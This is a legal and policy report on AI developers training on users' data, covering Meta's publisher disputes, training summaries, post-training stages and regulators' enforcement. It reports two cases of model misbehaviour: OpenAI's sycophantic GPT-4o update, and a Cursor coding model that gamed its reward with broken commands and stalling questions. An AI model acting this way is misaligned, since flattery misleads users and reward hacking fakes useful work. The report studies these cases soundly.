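In a Brazilian case under different law, Judge Guilherme Madeira Dezem of São Paulo granted three associations of newspapers, broadcasters and magazines an injunction against Meta on November 3. Gama (2026), in *Justiça proíbe Meta de usar conteúdo jornalístico sem autorização*, published by the newspaper association, reports that he found signs of copyright infringement and abuse of contract. Pires (2026), in *Liminar impede Meta de coletar dados de sites jornalísticos*, describes the terms as a contract of adhesion, a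 standard contract that the other party can only accept or reject whole. Account holders had to accept it to keep using their accounts.

Besides suspending part of the terms, the judge forbade Meta to collect or use the associations' content without authorisation, including to train AI, and ordered it to keep their members' accounts fully working even if they refuse the new terms. Meta faces a fine of 1 million reais a day if it disobeys, up to 100 million. The order on accounts may be the most useful part for publishers, because a right to refuse is worth little if they lose their Facebook readers by using it. That order protects only the associations' members, not Brazilian businesses in general.

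In Britain, the CMA (2026) opened an investigation on October 30 after complaints from the News Media Association and Movement for an Open Web. The CMA will examine whether Meta is dominant in a British market and, if so, whether it abused that position by requiring businesses to accept unfair terms. The CMA used the Competition Act 1998 because it has not given Meta the special status that would let it act under Britain's newer law on digital markets.

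CMA's *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta's commercial terms* (2026) covers Meta's existing terms as well as the revisions that prompted the investigation, so the case could continue even if Meta withdrew the revisions. The CMA expects its initial evidence-gathering to run until January 2027. Rijo (2026), in *Meta faces UK probe over planned terms to use publishers' content*, notes that Meta could be fined up to 10%, which under the 1998 act means 10% of worldwide turnover. The CMA can also impose temporary measures. It has not decided whether Meta broke the law. Stanciuc (2026), in *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers' content for AI*, reports that Meta welcomed "the opportunity to explain our approach".

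In the United States, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg asking him to withdraw the terms. The European Commission discussed them with Meta and welcomed the delay. On November 5 Meta took down the preview of the new terms and announced that they were paused and would not take effect on November 20. It gave no new date, and its existing terms remain in force.

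Besides a pause, the Norwegian publishers asked Meta to respect publishers' refusal to be scraped, to use journalism in AI products only under separate, voluntary and paid agreements, and not to disadvantage publishers on its platforms if they reject the new terms.

### Why Zoom and Meta backed down

Publicity alone doesn't explain why two companies retreated and three did not. It led Meta to delete "train" within a day of the first report, before anyone had won a ruling, but only the wording changed. Anthropic kept its change despite critical coverage.

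Legal action doesn't fully explain why firms back down either, because Zoom did so without facing any. The effect of legal action on Meta is hard to isolate, since its promise to consult came on the same day as the Norwegian ruling, and by the time it took the terms down it faced two injunctions and an investigation. The Norwegian ruling could not have stopped Meta from going ahead in Texas, yet the company paused the terms everywhere. It may have decided that separate terms for each country were not worth the trouble, or that more courts would rule against it.

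The bargaining power of the people affected fits the cases better. Anthropic and GitHub left their business customers out from the start, and Atlassian let its Enterprise customers refuse everything. These customers have lawyers, large budgets and a realistic option to leave. The new defaults applied to consumers, individual programmers and small organisations. By contrast, Zoom had put large companies and schools under the same licence as everybody else, and Meta offered national newspapers the same terms as small businesses with Instagram pages.

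The publishers had associations that could sue within days, a loss they could measure in licence fees, and newspapers in which to report the dispute. "Bargaining power" is not quite the right name for these advantages, because a newspaper that depends on Facebook for readers can't easily leave it, which is why competition authorities took an interest. A Claude user whose chats become training data has no such association and loses something much harder to price.

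Publishers could use competition law because Meta is plausibly dominant, and copyright law because they own their articles. Neither helps the person with the headaches much, because Anthropic has several large competitors and there is no licensing market for a few messages about nausea. That person would have to rely mainly on privacy and consumer law, whose enforcers rarely act within two weeks.

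Another explanation, which fits almost as well, is that Zoom and Meta gave people no way to refuse, while Anthropic and GitHub let them opt out. An opt-out lets the people who care most protect themselves, which leaves them less reason to organise on behalf of everyone else. The company loses little data, since few users opt out. Atlassian doesn't fit this explanation as neatly, since most of its customers can't refuse the use of their metadata. Perhaps combining and de-identifying the data was enough to prevent complaints, or perhaps few customers read the terms.

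Five cases are too few to show which explanation is right, but Meta's next draft will provide more evidence. If the strength of the opponents was decisive, Meta will probably exempt or pay news publishers and keep the clause for everyone else. If the main problem was the lack of a choice, it will probably let every business refuse. Stone has promised to consult "industry groups and leaders", which is unlikely to include small businesses like the hairdresser's.

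## What do the exemptions allow in frontier model training?

Frontier models learn mostly from web pages, public datasets and licensed archives. As far as public documents show, developers use people's conversations mainly in post-training, to learn what users ask and which answers they prefer. The legal case for using a conversation changes when the conversation moves from the log of a live service into the training data of a new model.

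### User data in the 2026 training summaries

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used to train each general-purpose model. They fill in a standard template, stating whether they used people's interactions with the model and whether they used interactions with their other products.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) answers "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, which covers ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. GPT-6 Astra reached the EU market only in September 2026, so the chats OpenAI had collected by then were with older models, which probably explains the "no". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, answers "yes" to both. Both companies therefore list users' chats as a source of training data, though someone who compared only the first answers would conclude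 that only Anthropic trains on them.

Anthropic writes that it may use a chat for training if the user sends feedback or "otherwise chooses to allow us to use their data". The second condition includes people who clicked through the 2025 pop-up without noticing that the switch allowing this was on.

Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its Muse Spark model also answers "yes" to both questions. It lists Facebook and Instagram as example sources, and on another page Meta adds people's interactions with its AI features. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists chats with the Gemini apps, with users' consent "where legally required".

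None of the four companies says how much user data it trained on. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must disclose which kinds of user data they used, such as text or images, and describe the products the data came from. A company that trained on ten thousand chats could file the same answer as one that trained on ten billion. *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, grades developers' summaries. It gives GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Muse Spark a D+ each for usefulness. The small developer Pleias gets an A+, so the template allows better answers. The lab found no summary for 46 models that it thinks need one.

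System cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's abilities and risks, reveal less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists public web data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data as training data, and doesn't mention users. Less than six weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported training Opus 5 on users' chats, so the omission is only weak evidence that the newer training data excludes such chats.

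### Scraped and licensed text

An improvement clause binds people who accepted a company's terms, and most people who wrote the text used in pre-training never did. Suppose the person with the headaches had described them on a public forum about health. Even if that person had never used a chatbot, a developer's crawler might copy the post, or the developer might find it in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that OpenAI and Anthropic both use.

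OpenAI says it designed its crawler to obey robots.txt, but only the forum's owner can edit that file. American developers seldom need an exemption for such posts. As King and colleagues note, California's act excludes most publicly available personal information, and Virginia's has a similar exclusion. The GDPR has no such exclusion, so a developer in Europe needs a legal basis for the forum post just as it does for the chat.

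A developer that licenses data depends on whatever permission the seller obtained. OpenAI reports that it has access to private archives through partnerships and that it gets further datasets from other companies, which it does not name. People whose words are in those archives may have agreed to another party's terms but not to OpenAI's.

King and colleagues report that developers have already scraped most of the English text they can find, which makes their customers' conversations more valuable and gives developers a reason to interpret broadly the clauses that let them use data to improve a service.

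### From chat log to training example

A chatbot company first logs the conversation, and the log can hold much more than the typed words. For example, Gemini apps can collect screen content, the address of the page being viewed, the names of smart-home devices and the user's general location, depending on the features someone uses (Google, 2026). The company can log what it needs to answer the question without an improvement exemption, because it is providing the service the user asked for, but it needs an exemption to copy the log into a training set.

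Next, software filters the logs and removes identifiers. OpenAI writes that its filters "reduce" personal information, so some may remain. Most American privacy duties no longer apply if nobody could reasonably link the filtered data to a person and the company meets other conditions, such as promising not to re-identify anyone. Free text is hard to filter that thoroughly, and if the filtering falls short, the company must again rely on a carve-out or clause.

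Employees or contractors may then read a sample of chats to judge the answers. The user loses the privacy of the conversation itself, even if the reader never learns their name. The developer's contract covers this reading if its improvement clause mentions human review. In California, the developer would cite the business purpose of checking and improving a service's quality; in Virginia, it would cite the exemption for internal research.

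Only some of the logged chats make good training examples. When GitHub built a model that predicts a programmer's next edit, it found that a small, carefully chosen dataset produced better models than a larger, less curated one. This undercuts any claim that a developer needs every chat, which matters for data minimisation. But it also gives developers a reason to collect everything first, because they can't know beforehand which chats will be useful.

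The selected examples go into supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate ideal answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that people or existing models write those answers. The user may therefore contribute only the question, but in the headache chat the question contains the user's symptoms, fear and lack of money. At this stage the developer depends fully on the exemption for improvement, which is "internal research" in Virginia, compatibility with the user's expectations in California, and legitimate interests in Europe.

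### Ratings as rewards

Reinforcement learning comes after fine-tuning. The developer gives the model a prompt, scores the answers it writes, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores can come from a reward model, a second model that the developer trains on people's ratings to predict which answers people would prefer. A reward model can score millions of new answers, so one user's thumbs-down can slightly affect the answers other users get.

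On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of changes to memory and the use of fresher data.

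The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, later called this the wrong decision, and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

OpenAI had a good claim to permission for every rating, since each user had pressed a feedback button. An exemption for improvement covers the attempt to improve a product, so nobody has to show that it got better. Opting out of training wouldn't have protected users, including anyone who feared a brain tumour, because they would have talked to the same sycophantic model as everyone else.

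Developers can also pay for ratings. Anthropic's system card describes paying crowd workers to choose between answers, and those workers know what their choices are for. This only somewhat weakens the argument that a developer needs its users' ratings, because a hired rater can judge which answer about headaches reads better but not whether it helped the person who had them.

### Accepted and rejected code

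Coding tools can learn from users who never rate anything. The code editor Cursor has a Tab feature that suggests the next edit, and the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company uses that keystroke as a reward when training the model.

In Cursor's simplified example, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 if it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, so the model learns to make suggestions only when *p* is above 25%. Cursor's real formula is more complicated, but the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

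The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, because reactions to an older version no longer show how to adjust the new one. Cursor therefore releases a version, collects reactions, trains on them and releases another, in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues apply the idea to a model that writes and edits code on request. Each cycle turns billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions into rewards, and can produce a new version of the model in about five hours. In a trial on users, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the project, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

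The model also found ways to earn rewards without helping. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail. Later it began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the rewards both times. As with the thumbs-up, "improvement" in training means a higher score on whatever the developer measures.

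Cursor relies on an improvement clause. Under its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may store and train on code, prompts and "editor actions" if a user turns off Privacy Mode. GitHub likewise lists "navigation patterns" and the outputs a user accepts or changes. A programmer who reads such a clause will probably think of the code and overlook the record of which suggestions they accept by pressing Tab.

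Developers have a stronger claim of necessity here than for ordinary chats, since no existing dataset contains people's reactions to a newly released model. But GitHub improved its edit model without training on customers' reactions. It trained the model on sessions from volunteers inside the company, used a large model to grade further suggestions, and measured customers' acceptance rates to decide which version to release. The November 2025 version made 24.5% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. These figures are similar to Cursor's, but the products and starting points differ, so the similarity proves little. GitHub later decided that volunteers weren't enough and began training on individual subscribers' data in April 2026, though a regulator could still reasonably ask why.

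### Safety classifiers and live tests

A developer trains safety classifiers on examples of harmful and harmless messages, so the user data it needs is flagged chats and their labels. It can often rely on security exemptions to use them. Virginia has a separate exemption for detecting and responding to fraud, harassment and illegal activity, and California lists security and integrity as a business purpose. In Europe, preventing misuse is easier to defend as a legitimate interest than improving a product. But these permissions wouldn't justify training a general model on the same chats.

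Live tests need the least user data. OpenAI shows a candidate model to a small number of users and compares it with the existing one on ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The company can count these and discard the conversations. This is close to the analytics that legislators probably had in mind, and every legal form of the exemption allows it fairly easily. The counts still matter to everyone who uses the product, since in April 2025 OpenAI gave them more weight than its expert testers' doubts.

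### How much a model memorises

A trained model consists of a very large number of numerical weights rather than a list of chats, and each training example shifts many of those weights slightly. The model can sometimes reproduce a passage from its training data word for word, which researchers call memorisation.

*LLMs Are Not Databases*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), argues that models don't usually memorise personal data. When researchers gave recent large models the start of a passage, the models continued it word for word in about 1–4% of cases. In a large study of open models, between 0.03% and 1.4% of outputs contained recoverable training text. When models do reproduce training text, it is mostly text that appears many times in the data, such as software licences and news boilerplate. ICLE concludes that models are unlikely to repeat a one-off fact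 about a private individual.

ICLE calculates a memorisation rate of 0.1% from a study of GPT-2, a 2019 model, in which researchers confirmed 604 memorised passages among more than 600,000 outputs. The researchers checked only 1,800 of those outputs, so the actual rate is at least 0.1% and could be higher. ICLE also reports that models disproportionately memorise predictable strings such as addresses and phone numbers, which are personal data.

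These studies mostly concern pre-training text, where a single message is a tiny part of trillions of words. Post-training datasets are much smaller, and a developer may show the model the same example more than once. These differences, like King and Saade's findings, suggest that the risk is higher for chats than for web pages. How much higher is unclear, because developers don't appear to have published how often their models repeat users' conversations.

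Mireshghallah and Li think memorisation gets too much attention. They analysed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection for chats. Few dealt with other risks, such as a model that infers where someone lives from harmless details. Their criticism has merit, because hackers, reviewers and courts can read a stored log directly, without having to extract it from a model.

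The legality of training doesn't depend on memorisation either, and ICLE sets that question aside. Purpose limitation applies when a developer trains a model on the headache chat, whether or not the model reproduces any of it.

### Unlearning and deletion

The sure way to remove a chat's influence on a model is to retrain the model without that chat. Atlassian promises this for its small models, but no developer will retrain a model on more than 10 trillion tokens at one person's request.

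Machine unlearning is an attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. ICLE calls these techniques immature because they can make the model worse or fail to remove information spread across many weights. Success is also hard to prove because a developer would have to show that no prompt brings the information back. A filter that blocks someone's name from answers is much easier to build, but it leaves the weights unchanged.

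OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update in about a day because it still had the previous version. Returning to an earlier version works if the unwanted data arrived with a recent update, but it also discards everything else in that update. With a new version every five hours, going back far enough to remove one programmer's contribution could mean discarding months of everyone else's contributions.

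A chat can also influence models that never trained on it. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate some of the training data for GPT-6 Astra, so if the headache chat helped train GPT-5.5, it may have slightly influenced Astra too. The effect of a single chat is negligible. But a model deletion order requires a firm to destroy models built with unlawfully used data, and if that data included millions of chats, this influence would complicate the order because it might have to cover successor models too.

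Deleting a chat still keeps it out of future training sets and, apart from the exceptions for rated, flagged and de-identified chats, eventually removes it from the company's systems. But deletion doesn't change a model that has already learned from the chat, so the user has to delete it quickly. OpenAI collected some of GPT-6 Astra's training data as late as August 6, 2026, four weeks before the model's release.

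Courts can also suspend deletion. In May 2025, a federal court hearing the *New York Times*' suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that consumers had deleted, according to Mireshghallah and Li. That duty ended for new chats in September 2025.

### The same chat in Virginia, California and Ireland

Three adults, one each in Richmond, Los Angeles and Dublin, describe the same headaches to the same chatbot. Each mentions that a doctor has diagnosed migraine, which makes the chat sensitive under Virginia's act as well. They have free accounts, the privacy policy mentions training, and they leave the training setting on. Each later asks how many painkillers would be dangerous. A classifier flags the question, and each user gives the answer a thumbs-down. Months later, after the company has released a new model, all three ask the company to delete everything.

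"Barred" in the table means barred unless the user explicitly consents or another exception applies. Several entries are judgment calls on questions no court has decided.

| Stage | Virginia | California | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging the chat to answer it | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed with explicit consent |
| Filtering out identifiers | Allowed | Allowed | Doubtful |
| Human review to improve answers | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Barred |
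| Fine-tuning the next model | Doubtful | Doubtful | Barred |
| Training a reward model on the rated chat | Doubtful | Probably allowed | Barred |
| Training a safety classifier on the flagged chat | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Doubtful |
| Counting the thumbs-down in a live test | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Keeping the stored chat after the deletion request | Doubtful | Probably barred | Barred |
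| Continuing to offer the trained model | Probably allowed | Doubtful | Doubtful |

In Richmond, the doubtful entries depend on whether training counts as "internal research". If it doesn't, the developer needs specific, informed consent to use the diagnosis, and a setting left on by default or a thumbs-down is unlikely to provide it. Human review and classifier training are easier to defend as internal research because both stay inside the company.

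The user in Los Angeles has a better claim to deletion because California's exceptions don't include product research. Under California's test of consumer expectations, the reward model is easier to justify than fine-tuning, because someone who clicks thumbs-down expects the company to use the rating. The entry for the trained model is doubtful because California hasn't explained how a deletion request would apply to a trained model.

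Medical privacy law doesn't protect either American. ICLE notes that HIPAA binds health-care providers, insurers and their suppliers. It therefore doesn't apply when someone describes symptoms directly to a chatbot company.

The ban on processing health data accounts for most of the Dublin column. The ban applies even to answering the user's question, though a developer can argue that someone who types in symptoms to get advice has agreed to that use. It also complicates filtering, because software has to process a diagnosis to remove it. A regulator would be unwise to object to that if the developer does nothing else with the health details. Once those details are removed, the developer could plausibly rely on legitimate interests to train on the rest. The trained model's legal status is doubtful because it depends on whether anyone could extract the user's data from the model.

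A developer probably logs roughly where its users are, so it could keep the Dublin chat out of its training set. The person in Dublin would still be using a model trained on the chats from Richmond and Los Angeles.

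## What have regulators done to firms that relied on improvement?

Regulators have fined companies for training on people's data, suspended the training, and made several American companies destroy models. No regulator appears to have ordered a frontier developer to destroy a general-purpose model. Regulators have mostly negotiated changes with the largest developers.

| Case | Data | Firm's reason for using them | Legal theory | Remedy | The trained model |
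|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, US, 2021 | Photos in a storage app | Developing face recognition | Deception about face recognition and deletion | Deletion of data and models | Had to be destroyed |
| WW/Kurbo, US, 2022 | Children's details in a weight-loss app | Running the app | No valid parental consent, and kept too long | $1.5 million and deletion of data and models | Any model built on the data had to be destroyed |
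| Amazon's Alexa, US, 2023 | Voice recordings, including children's, and locations | Improving speech recognition, among others | Kept too long, despite deletion requests | $25 million and deletion of some data | Kept |
| Amazon's Ring, US, 2023 | Videos from home cameras | Improving and developing products | Unfair use without consent | $5.8 million and deletion of data and models | Models built on the videos had to be destroyed |
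| Meta, Brazil, 2024 | Public posts | Legitimate interests | Inadequate legal basis, poor notice, risks to children | Two-month suspension | No deletion |
| X's Grok, Ireland, 2024 | Public posts by Europeans | X said it complied with the GDPR | Unlawful processing and an urgent risk to rights | Promise to a court to delete the posts | Not covered |
| OpenAI, Italy, 2024 | Data used to train ChatGPT | Contract, later legitimate interests | No adequate legal basis, poor transparency | €15 million fine, annulled in 2026 | No deletion |

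### Everalbum's face recognition models

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos. Between 2017 and 2019 it extracted millions of faces from users' pictures to develop face recognition, which it also sold to businesses under the name Paravision. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm* describes two deceptions that the FTC alleged. Everalbum had implied that it would apply face recognition only if users switched on a feature called Friends, although the feature was on by default. It had also promised to delete the content of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept it indefinitely. The company settled in 2021 without admitting or denying the allegations.

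The settlement required Everalbum to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from Ever's users (quoted in Haislmaier and Sudentas, 2021). The words "in part" make this remedy severe, because a company would have to delete a model trained on a thousand datasets even if only one was unlawful. If an order against a chatbot company used the same definition, the company could have to delete a whole model because of one batch of improperly used chats.

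Haislmaier and Sudentas thought this was the first FTC settlement of its kind. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* cites an earlier order, issued in 2019 against the political data firm Cambridge Analytica. Both can be right, because the firm was bankrupt by then and did not negotiate a settlement.

FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the remedy an "important course correction". According to JOLT Digest, he contrasted it with earlier settlements in which Google paid $170 million over children's data and Facebook paid $5 billion for deceiving users, but both kept the algorithms they had built. A large company can treat a fine as the price of the data, but this is harder if it also loses what it made with the data.

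Everalbum paid no fine. The FTC usually can't impose one for a first deceptive practice, which gives it another reason to demand deletion. The final order also requires the company to get affirmative consent before using anyone's biometric information, including to develop new models, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*.

The loss may not have hurt Paravision much, since the company said it had already released a newer model that used no photos from Ever. LexBlog expected big companies in particular to absorb deletion orders, because they could collect more data and rebuild a model within days or weeks. That was a fair assessment of face recognition in 2021, but a frontier model takes far longer to rebuild and costs far more. A deletion order would hurt even the largest developer, so a regulator or judge would be more hesitant to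 impose one.

### Children's data, Alexa and Ring

In 2022 the FTC used the same remedy against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, whose weight-loss app accepted children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the companies had collected children's data without valid parental consent and kept it too long, in breach of COPPA. They paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy the data and any models they had built with it. The case was about consent and retention rather than training, and it is unclear whether WW had many such models.

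In May 2023, the FTC and the Justice Department brought a case against Amazon over its voice assistant, Alexa. Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and sometimes kept the transcripts even then. Amazon said it did so to respond to commands, let parents review the recordings, and improve Alexa's speech recognition. Children speak differently from adults, so their recordings were useful training data.

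The FTC argued that a general wish to improve a product does not entitle a company to keep a child's data indefinitely under COPPA. It did not dispute that Amazon's recordings were useful. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya wrote, "Machine learning is no excuse to break the law." Amazon denied breaking the law but paid $25 million.

Amazon also had to delete certain recordings and the data in inactive children's accounts. The order forbids it to create or improve models with recordings and location data that people have asked it to delete. Amazon did not have to destroy the speech models it had already trained, so they kept whatever they had learned from a child's voice even if a parent had asked Amazon to delete the recordings.

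On the same day, the FTC announced a harsher remedy against Ring, an Amazon-owned maker of home security cameras. Ring had let employees and contractors view customers' private videos and had used the videos to train algorithms. A clause deep in its terms gave it the right to use recordings to improve and develop products, but the FTC did not accept this as consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete the videos it had wrongly reviewed and the models it had derived from them.

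Ring is the American case that bears most directly on improvement clauses, because the company had disclosed the use, though not clearly, and still had to delete its models. But the case was settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's view, and it also involved staff watching people in their bedrooms. A company that trains on chats, asks users for permission on a visible screen and respects refusals would have a much better defence.

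The FTC didn't explain why it let Amazon keep Alexa's models but made it delete Ring's. The most likely reason is that Alexa's speech recognition was also trained on a huge number of recordings from adults, and that deleting it would have disabled a product in millions of homes. Ring could delete a few video models and still sell cameras. If that was the reasoning, it favours developers of general models, whose products depend on one very large model and on data from many sources.

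### The FTC and language models

In February 2024, FTC staff warned in a blog post that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it started using people's data for AI training and told them only through a surreptitious, retroactive amendment to its terms. The FTC had acted on the same principle in 2004, when it settled with Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had collected customers' details, rewritten its privacy policy, and then rented the details out under the new policy.

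The FTC staff's warning was about changes that are both secret and retroactive, so it doesn't cover a company that announces a change openly and applies it only to new data. The warning also appeared in a blog post, which doesn't bind anyone, including the FTC.

In March 2026 the FTC settled a later case with the dating site OkCupid and its owner, Match Group. In 2014 OkCupid had given nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a developer of image recognition, for training. The FTC alleged deception because OkCupid's privacy policy had not allowed for such a transfer. The companies paid no fine, but the order bars them from misrepresenting how they share data. It does not bind Clarifai, which trained on the photos, and it came almost twelve years after the transfer.

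The FTC is investigating frontier developers. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A subpoena is a request for evidence, not an accusation, and it is unclear whether the requests for privacy policies concern training on chats.

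If the FTC found that a developer had lied about training, it could seek deletion of the model, with Everalbum as precedent. Current politics make that less likely. In December 2025 the agency cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, after the White House told it to review orders that burdened AI innovation.

The FTC's cases rest on deception, a serious invasion of privacy or the special law for children. None holds that a company needs an adult's permission to train on a chat if it has honestly said that it will.

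### Italy's fine and the Court of Rome

European regulators can question the training itself, because the GDPR requires a legal basis for it. Italy's regulator, the Garante, was the first to do so with a frontier developer. On March 30, 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, ten days after a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks.

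To bring ChatGPT back to Italy, OpenAI had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training and choose between consent and legitimate interests. It chose legitimate interests and gave Europeans a form for objecting. Ireland's regulator had similarly ruled two months earlier that WhatsApp could not rely on its contract with users as a legal basis for improving its service.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated November 2, 2024, which it announced in December. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* lists the other charges, which were that OpenAI had not notified the Garante of a data breach, had explained its practices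 poorly, had no system for checking ages, and had not run a public information campaign that the Garante had ordered earlier. Along with the fine, the Garante ordered another campaign, to run for six months on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. It did not ask OpenAI to delete a model.

OpenAI appealed, and a Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on March 18, 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that the ruling rests almost entirely on one procedural point. ADVANT Nctm notes that the court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the court held that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI at all.

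Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule, a company with its main European base in one country answers chiefly to that country's regulator for processing that affects several countries. OpenAI had no such base when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 or when the breach happened, but it had one in Ireland by the time the Garante reached its decision.

So nobody has ruled on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training the early versions of ChatGPT, and none of the new inquiries that Ireland's regulator announced in 2025 concerned OpenAI. PPC Land treats the case as evidence of a structural weakness in European enforcement, which is fair if a company under investigation can change its regulator by opening an office. The one-stop shop is meant to spare companies thirty investigations of the same conduct, but it would work better here if the second regulator had to finish the first one's case.

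Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the European record in its subtitle as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". This slightly understates enforcement, because in 2025 the Garante also fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly for lacking a legal basis. But Luka is a small company, and the fine on OpenAI was the only such fine on a frontier developer.

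### Ireland's case over Grok

In 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), the lead regulator for most large American technology companies, took X to court. X had been training Grok on Europeans' public posts since May 7. According to The Journal's *Dispute between X and data watchdog over using personal data* (2024), the DPC said X had refused to stop using the posts or to delay the next version of Grok.

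On August 8 the DPC applied to the High Court under a section of Irish law that lets it seek an urgent order to suspend, restrict or prohibit processing. This was the first time it had used the power as Europe's lead regulator (Data Protection Commission, 2024). X denied any breach and called the orders "draconian", but agreed the same day to suspend its use of posts it had processed up to August 1. The judge, Leonie Reynolds, remarked that X introduced its safeguards months after the processing began, and not for all users at once.

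The case ended on September 4, less than four weeks after it started. X gave the court a permanent undertaking to delete the posts and not to process them, and X's lawyer said the company had already deleted them. The judge made no order and did not rule on whether the training had been lawful.

The undertaking, as The Journal reports it, covers the posts but does not mention a model. Reynolds had said that X appeared to be using the posts to train the first version of Grok. X therefore gave up posts it had already used, but the undertaking did not stop it from keeping a model trained on them.

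The DPC returned to the question in April 2025, when it opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok (Data Protection Commission, 2025). The inquiry also covers purpose limitation. At the end of 2025 the DPC was still gathering information after several rounds of questions (Data Protection Commission, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). A second inquiry, announced in February 2026, concerns sexualised images that people made with Grok, not training (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

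The first inquiry could produce Europe's first real decision on training by a frontier developer. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board accepted that a regulator may order a developer to erase a model it trained unlawfully if milder measures would not work. No European regulator has yet ordered a large developer to do this.

### Brazil's suspension of Meta

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, acted fastest. Meta's new privacy policy, which allowed it to train AI on Brazilians' public posts, took effect on June 26, 2024. On July 2 the ANPD suspended that part of the policy and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. It doubted that legitimate interests could justify the training, and objected that Meta had told users too little, made it too hard to opt out and failed to protect children's data.

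Meta responded by switching off its generative AI features in Brazil and negotiating with the ANPD. On August 30 the ANPD lifted the suspension after Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, simplify its objection form and open it to people without accounts, and leave out the data of under-18s for the time being. Meta could then train on the posts of adults who didn't object.

The suspension led to better notice and an easier opt-out before Meta could have done much training. It did not change the default, so Meta still trained on the data of Brazilians who ignored the notification, as it would have under the original policy. The injunction that a São Paulo judge granted publishers in November 2026 goes further by barring Meta from using their content without authorisation.

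### Meta and LinkedIn in Ireland

Most European regulation of training happens before any case begins. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which companies show the regulator a product before launch. The regulator examined about 180 AI products and services this way between 2021 and 2025, and most reviews ended in recommendations (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

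Meta told the Data Protection Commission (DPC) in March 2024 that it planned to train on Europeans' public posts, and paused the plan in June after the DPC raised concerns. *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the changes Meta had made by the time it was ready to start training on May 27, 2025, which included notifying every user, giving them more time to object and an easier form for doing so, and adding filters and de-identification. These are largely the safeguards that persuaded the Cologne court to let the training proceed.

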